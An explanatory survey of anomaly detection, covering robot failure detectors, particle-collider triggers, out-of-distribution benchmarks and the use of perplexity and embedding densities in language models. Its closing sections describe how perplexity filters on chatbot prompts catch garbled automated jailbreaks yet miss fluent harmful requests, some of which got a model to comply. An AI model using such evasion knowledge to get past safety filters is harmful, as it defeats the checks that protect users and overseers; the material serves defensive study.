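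Thresholds set in the original conditions often became useless when conditions changed. In one test, the towel started out crumpled next to an unfamiliar blue spatula, and in another the robot had to wipe with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. With the original thresholds, many of the scores flagged most runs, including successful ones. Thresholds set in the new conditions worked better, although Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the successful runs there were so slow or jerky that an alarm was perhaps justified. Recalibration also needs data, and each new condition had only about 14 successful runs for setting the width of the accepted range, too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below about 7%.

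### Adding a second signal

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, retested the flow score on five other tasks. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 0.55 for pushing a T-shaped block to 0.92 for pushing a chair. They attribute many false alarms to unfamiliar situations that the policy can handle, so their own detector, FIPER, combines the unfamiliarity of recent observations with the spread of the actions the policy generates when sampled several times from the same observation. A wide spread suggests that the policy is uncertain about what to do.

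FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its signals exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues compared this rule with raising an alarm when either signal does, and tested both rules with two kinds of threshold. The first, a conformal band, guarantees a limit on false alarms over a whole run. The second, simpler kind is set separately for each moment and lacks that guarantee.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
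|---|---|---|---|
| both signals | conformal band | 72% | 16% |
| both signals | separate for each moment | 91% | 35% |
| either signal | conformal band | 98% | 82% |
| either signal | separate for each moment | 100% | 95% |

The target false alarm rates were between 1% and 10%, so even the best row's rate is above the target range. The guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions, but the tests also included successful runs in unfamiliar conditions. If one run in ten failed, the second row would give 91 correct alarms and 315 false ones per thousand runs, so 22% of alarms would be correct.

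In the example with a million inputs a day, a second signal with the same error rates could help a lot. If the two signals' errors are independent, raising an alarm only when both flag an input gives 64 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 39% of alarms are real. Raising an alarm when either flags an input catches 96 anomalies but gives about 19,900 false alarms. If the second signal makes the same errors as the first, it adds nothing. Two density models trained on the same pixels would be a poor pair because both would probably fail to flag the same simple images. FIPER's signals are more promising because one depends on the robot's observations and the other on its planned actions.

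*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) proposes a method for surgery that is similar to FAIL-Detect and also sets its threshold from successful runs.

### Choosing which particle collisions to keep

False alarms matter less when an alarm only causes a computer to save some data. CMS, one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, observes collisions 40 million times a second and cannot store them all. According to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025), the first stage of selection, called the trigger, has 3.8 microseconds to discard 99.75% of these events. Most triggers select events that match patterns physicists expect, so they could permanently discard events containing an unexpected particle.

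CMS therefore added two anomaly detectors, AXOL1TL and CICADA (Vami, 2026, *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*). AXOL1TL examines a summary of each event, such as its candidate muons and its total energy. CICADA examines the pattern of energy deposits before other software interprets it. Both are trained on randomly selected collisions, on the assumption that new physics would look unusual in these representations. According to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026), CICADA is allotted about 150 events a second that no other trigger selects, or roughly one event in 270,000.

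In 2024, the two detectors selected more than four billion events, and the events that only they selected took up less than 1% of the first stage's output. Known particles such as the Z boson stand out clearly among the events AXOL1TL selected, which suggests that the selection is physically sensible. Physicists have not yet searched these events for new particles.

The choice of score matters here too. In 2025, CMS changed how AXOL1TL extracts features and replaced its score, which came from the network's compressed code, with the reconstruction error. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that the new version detected most, but not all, of the simulated signals better at the same total rate. *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* (2026) describes a flow model for trigger hardware that scores events by their position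 in a latent Gaussian, much as FAIL-Detect does. ATLAS, another detector at the collider, has begun more cautiously, with a first anomaly trigger that keeps one event a second at the first stage, against a target of 500.

In a separate search of stored data, CMS tested five anomaly detection methods on pairs of particle jets. Each method kept the 1% of events it ranked most anomalous, and physicists looked for a bump in the distribution of their masses. A new particle would produce many events of similar mass, so the conclusion does not depend on any single alarm. One method initially gave heavy events high scores only because they were rare, so the physicists let its threshold vary with mass.

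In the comparison, all five methods were more sensitive to the two simulated signals than a search without such a selection, but less sensitive than a search designed for the signal. When the jets had three prongs, a selection designed for two-pronged jets did worse than no selection. None of the methods found a significant excess in the real data.

CMS also tested one approach on a known particle, the top quark. A classifier comparing two mixed samples, without labels, detected it with a significance of more than ten standard deviations. An analysis of what made the flagged events unusual then gave the quark's approximate mass and showed that its jets had three prongs. Other operators could similarly test their detectors on a known fault, although a detector that finds one fault might still miss others.

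### Testing on unseen kinds of anomaly

Developers often use examples of anomalies to choose a score or threshold and then test the detector on more anomalies of the same kind. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, showed how misleading this can be. Their procedure, OD-test, takes normal inputs from one image dataset, anomalies for tuning from a second, and anomalies for the final test from a third.

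Shafaei and colleagues ran each method on 308 combinations of three datasets, with equal numbers of normal inputs and anomalies, so guessing would be right half the time. A classifier trained to tell the first two datasets apart did so almost perfectly, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the anomalies came from the third. Even the best method averaged below 80% on realistic images. An autoregressive density model did worse than guessing in some settings, and they suspected this was because its estimates are unreliable far from the training data. They also stated that a perfect density estimator could solve the problem, an assumption that Le Lan and Dinh later challenged.

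*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a small example of the same problem. A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Training on anomalies can also harm performance on the main task. A classifier trained to be uncertain about foreign images lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on altered versions of familiar images, which many users would want it to classify correctly.

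Some anomalies of the same kind can also be harder to detect than others. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on skin photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of industrial parts. On skin photographs, one common detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink marks than for black ones, although black is less like the skin lesions' colour. A flow model also did significantly worse on ink that did not resemble the lesions. They suggest that the features of normal images already vary a lot with colour, so many detectors give such differences little weight. A test with red ink alone would therefore have overstated these detectors' performance. The evidence for industrial parts is thinner, with only 16 inked metal nuts and 18 inked pills.

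### What a safety claim needs

A hospital that used the CT detector could not defend the claim that it recognises unfamiliar scans. It could defend a narrower claim that specified:

1. **The representation and the reason for it.** The detector examines single cross-sections, at one brightness setting and only inside the body. One reason for using cross-sections is that needles and ascites are visible in them.
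2. **The kinds of anomaly.** Each needs its own detection rate at the threshold in use, because an average can hide a poor result for ascites.
3. **Results on kinds that nobody used for tuning.** For example, the hospital could tune the detector on needles and test it on stents.
4. **A plan for recalibration.** A new scanner may change what normal images look like, so the hospital needs recent scans that someone has confirmed to be normal.
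5. **A second signal that fails differently.** A check on whether the outlined liver has a plausible size and shape would depend on the model's output instead of the scan's appearance.

A rise in the number of alarms can be a sign that the detector needs recalibration. In the example with a million inputs, a false alarm rate that doubled to 2% would produce about 20,000 alarms a day instead of 10,000. But recalibration restores only the false alarm rate. If it raises the threshold, the detector may miss anomalies that it used to catch, so the hospital would have to measure the detection rates again.

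All these measurements concern accidental anomalies. An attacker can choose inputs that the detector accepts, so a detection rate measured on accidental faults does not apply to attacks.

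## Perplexity as a warning signal in language models

Likelihood alarms are convenient to use on text because language models already compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability the model assigns to the whole text. This takes almost no extra computation and avoids the bounds or numerical approximations that many image models need. The model's probability may still differ from how often people write such a text.

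### The perplexity of a four-word sentence

Suppose a model assigns the following probabilities to the tokens of a short sentence, each given the tokens before it. The last column gives the negative base-2 logarithm of each probability.

| Token | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| kettle | 1/4,096 | 12 |
| is | 1/4 | 2 |
| boiling | 1/4 | 2 |

The sentence has a probability of about one in a million, or 20 bits. Its perplexity is

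(1 / probability of the text)^(1 / number of tokens) = 2^(20/4) = 32

A model that had to choose among 32 equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity.

If the sentence continues with "over", which has a probability of 1/2, its total probability halves, but its perplexity falls from 32 to 18. Ranking texts by total probability makes long texts look anomalous because they are long. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found that total probability was highly sensitive to length and used perplexity instead. But averaging over tokens can hide a local fault. A scanned report with 990 ordinary tokens at 4 bits each and ten corrupted ones at 15 bits each has a perplexity of 17.3, compared with 16 for a clean copy.

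Perplexity also depends on how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose another model splits "kettle" into "ket", with a probability of 1/2,048, and "tle", with a probability of 1/2. The sentence is as probable as before, but it now has five tokens and a perplexity of 16. Perplexities from models with different tokens are therefore not directly comparable. Dividing by the number of characters instead would avoid this problem, but a Chinese character usually carries more information than a Latin letter.

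### When the most probable output is empty

The most probable output of a language model can be very unlike its usual outputs. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for a model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English news sentences. Translation systems normally use beam search, which extends a few promising partial translations and may miss the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne used an exact search instead. Adding words can only lower a translation's probability, so the search could abandon any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

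The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Beam search failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences, and these failures kept its translations usable. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while exact search scored 2.1.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) found the same problem in larger models, including the general language model LLaMA-7B and two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions.

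| Model | Task | Most probable output is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer base (2019) | English to German | 51.8% |
| Transformer big (2019) | English to German | 25.8% |
| MarianMT (2023 test) | Chinese to English | 57.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | following instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (fine-tuned LLaMA) | following instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco (fine-tuned LLaMA) | following instructions | 7.7% |

An empty output can be more probable than any good translation because each good translation has such a low probability. If each of 30 tokens has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 44,000. An empty output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is then more probable, although sampling from the model would rarely produce it. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) makes this point about translation models and concludes that the most probable output is a poor basis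 for judging them.

Yoshida and colleagues show that even a perfectly trained model can behave this way, although Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a small share of the training examples instead contain one of ten bad outputs. A perfect model gives each bad output a higher probability than any good abstract unless that share is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. Like the cold store's calibration readings, the bad outputs are rare but very similar to each other.

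This explanation predicts that the empty output will be the most probable one mainly where there are many good answers. The evidence is mostly consistent with this. When LLaMA's most probable output was not empty, it was usually the answer to a factual question with a single answer. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) studied models that produce the inflected forms of words, a task with few correct answers, and found that the empty string was almost never the most probable output. These results do not rule out estimation error as a further cause.

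Perplexity would flag the empty translation in the example above. It is a single end marker with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so its perplexity is 10,000, compared with 1.4 for the good translation. But because perplexity adjusts for length, an alarm for high perplexity would miss long, predictable outputs. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a translation model that copies its input once in a billion times. If the copy is 100 tokens long, its perplexity is only 1.2. The alarm would also miss models that get stuck repeating a phrase, since *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports surprisingly low perplexity for such loops.

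### Unfamiliar styles and unfamiliar categories

Arora and colleagues compared perplexity with a classifier's confidence as ways of detecting unfamiliar text. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on normal texts and flagged texts with high perplexity. They also fine-tuned a classifier for a task such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, and flagged texts for which its highest class probability was low.

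They distinguished background shifts from semantic shifts. A background shift changes features that do not affect the correct label, such as style or genre. A semantic shift changes features that affect the label, for example by introducing categories absent from the training data. The table gives AUROCs for some of their tests.

| Normal texts | Anomalies | Kind of shift | Perplexity | Classifier's confidence |
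|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | business reviews | background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Long film reviews | business reviews | background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| News in 5 categories | news in 36 other categories | semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Encyclopedia entries in 4 categories | entries in 10 other categories | semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews | reviews minimally edited to reverse the verdict | semantic | 0.535 | 0.637 |
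| Pairs of sentences | pairs with a phrase added five times | background | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| Pairs of sentences | near-identical pairs with a word changed to its opposite | semantic | 0.045 | 0.553 |

Perplexity did better than the classifier on 11 of 12 ordinary dataset pairs with a background shift, but the classifier did better on both ordinary pairs with a semantic shift. Arora and colleagues found a similar division in a simulation with exact densities, so estimation error is not the only cause. An exact density depends on every feature of a text, including many irrelevant to the task, and these can outweigh a small change in meaning.

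In the last two rows, perplexity ranks the anomalies as more normal than the normal texts because repetition is easy to predict. A simple classifier that counted words and had examples of the anomalies could still tell them apart, with AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.973 on the same tests.

Perplexity may also correctly flag unfamiliar texts that the classifier can handle. The classifier trained on short film reviews was 94.4% accurate on business reviews, which perplexity would nearly always flag, and 93.8% accurate on film reviews. Alarms would have been useful for another pair of datasets, where perplexity had an AUROC of 0.946 and the classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%.

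More recent work supports using perplexity as a measure of familiarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and found that a statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its word sequences appeared in those data. The paper also found that probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to judge whether a statement is true, became less accurate as perplexity rose.

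A density ratio is another option. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare a text's likelihood under a model fine-tuned on normal data with its likelihood under the original model, which serves as the background model. This may help with repetition, since both models should assign high likelihood to repeated phrases. *Trust The Typical* argues that running two models takes a lot of compute and that the original model has to cover every kind of anomaly.

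### Perplexity of summaries and translations

A system that writes summaries or translations can also measure the perplexity of its own output. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested whether this perplexity reveals unfamiliar inputs. They trained a summarization model on BBC news and gave it other news articles, forum posts and dialogues. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

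Ren and colleagues compared perplexity with a score based on embeddings. They averaged the vectors that the network computes for the tokens of a text, and fitted a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to these averages for the training data. A new text with average vector z gets the score

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This squared Mahalanobis distance equals twice the negative log-density under the Gaussian, apart from a constant. Flagging large distances therefore applies Bishop's low-density rule to embeddings instead of words.

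Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated most of these tests in *AP-OOD*. The table gives AUROCs from both papers for scores based on the model's output.

| Anomalies | Perplexity, Ren | Perplexity, Hofmann | Mahalanobis, Ren | Mahalanobis, Hofmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
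| Reddit stories | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

In both papers, embeddings worked better than perplexity for summaries, especially for other news articles. Ren and colleagues improved the embedding score further by subtracting the distance to a second Gaussian fitted to general web text, which turns the score into a density ratio. The resulting score had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on every summarization dataset.

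The results for translation are less consistent. Both groups trained similar models on the same English–French data, but perplexity had an AUROC of 0.34 on information-technology texts in Ren and colleagues' test and 0.91 in Hofmann and colleagues'. For film subtitles, the figures were 0.36 and 0.91. Ren and colleagues trained for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000, which may partly explain the difference. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity works better for translation than for summarization because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries, but this cannot explain why the two translation experiments differ.

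Perplexity was also a weaker guide to quality on unfamiliar inputs. In Ren and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between low perplexity and human ratings of summaries was 0.256 for BBC articles but only 0.068 for casual dialogues. Across all the rated datasets, the correlation was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the embedding-based density ratio and 0.415 for the two combined. The signals complement each other because perplexity also reflects how many outputs are plausible, while the embeddings measure how far a text is from the training data.

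Perplexity sometimes works better than embeddings. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, a small general language model, on the input texts themselves. Its perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the Mahalanobis distance. It detected tweets almost perfectly, at 0.99, but was no better than guessing on companies' annual reports, at 0.48. They point out that the training data for larger chatbots are often secret, and that several stages of training make it unclear which distribution should count as normal.

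### Filters on prompts

Some automated attacks on chatbots produce garbled strings of words and symbols. People rarely type such strings, so a filter that blocks prompts with high perplexity can stop many of these attacks. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), removing the 20% of prompts with the highest perplexity left 213 prompts from one such attack, but more than 1,000 from each of three attacks that produce fluent text.

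A perplexity filter cannot detect a harmful request written in ordinary prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one on 3,000 records of attacks that used fluent language. No record's perplexity score exceeded any of the five thresholds, although 346 of the attacks got the model to comply. The paper describes this as a failure of deployment rather than design, since the filter's developers had warned that it would not work on prompts written by people.

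Harmless text can also have high perplexity. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) lists technical documentation, multilingual text and specialist jargon as examples. In a test on financial documents in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), genuine passages had an average perplexity of 20.1 and malicious ones 11.4, which gave a perplexity filter an AUROC of 0.197.

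As in the cold store, the false alarms can all fall on one kind of normal input. Suppose 1% of harmless prompts are in a language that was rare in the training data, and these prompts have the highest perplexities of any harmless prompts. A filter with a 1% false alarm rate could then block all of them and no other harmless prompts.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a perplexity filter is the best test only if harmful prompts become more common relative to harmless ones as perplexity rises. This is plausible for garbled strings, which harmless users hardly ever send. But the perplexity of readable prompts depends largely on their language, vocabulary and subject, so a filter can flag a harmless question in Faroese about bus times and miss a request in plain English for help with stalking someone.

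### Densities of embeddings and activations

A detector can instead look for unusual meanings. *Trust The Typical* uses three embedding models to compare each new text with about 40,000 safe prompts. It measures, for example, whether the text is as close to a safe prompt as that prompt's nearest neighbours are. It fits a model to these measurements for safe texts and flags texts with unusual values. The table gives results for one version of the detector, trained only on safe examples.

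| Texts treated as anomalies | AUROC | Safe texts flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.99 | 2% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.96 | 17% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0.86 | 45% |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 0.76 | 68% |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 0.61 | 88% |

The best results may overstate how well the detector recognises harm. The safe texts came from collections of instructions for chatbots, and the offensive ones from social media, so the detector could have separated many of them by style alone. When the safe and harmful texts were alternative replies from the same dataset, the AUROC was about 0.5. *Trust The Typical* attributes this to toxic content among the supposedly safe replies and to the alternatives being very similar.

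One could also model the density of a chatbot's own activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. This needs no separate embedding model, and the activations may capture distinctions that matter to the chatbot's behaviour. But one still has to choose a layer and a way to combine the activations across tokens. Each layer changes the coordinates non-linearly, so even exact densities at two layers can rank the same texts differently.

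Averaging over tokens can hide an anomaly. In an example from Hofmann and colleagues, every normal text has one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while every anomaly has one near (−1, 1) and another near (1, −1). All the averages lie near (0, 0), so even an exact density of the averages cannot separate the two groups. Their detector, AP-OOD, instead learns which tokens to weight more heavily. On the input embeddings of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.69 for the Mahalanobis distance. It learned its weights from normal texts, but the researchers chose its settings using general web text as examples of anomalies.

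*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains diffusion models on language model activations. It suggests that a high loss, meaning the diffusion model reconstructs an activation poorly, might flag unusual activations, but leaves this to future work. The method models each token's activations separately, so a detector based on it could catch the anomalies in Hofmann and colleagues' example, because each of their tokens is in an unusual place. It would miss a text with both tokens near (1, 1), because each token looks normal on its own. A detector that averages the tokens would catch that text, because the tokens' average is far from (0, 0).
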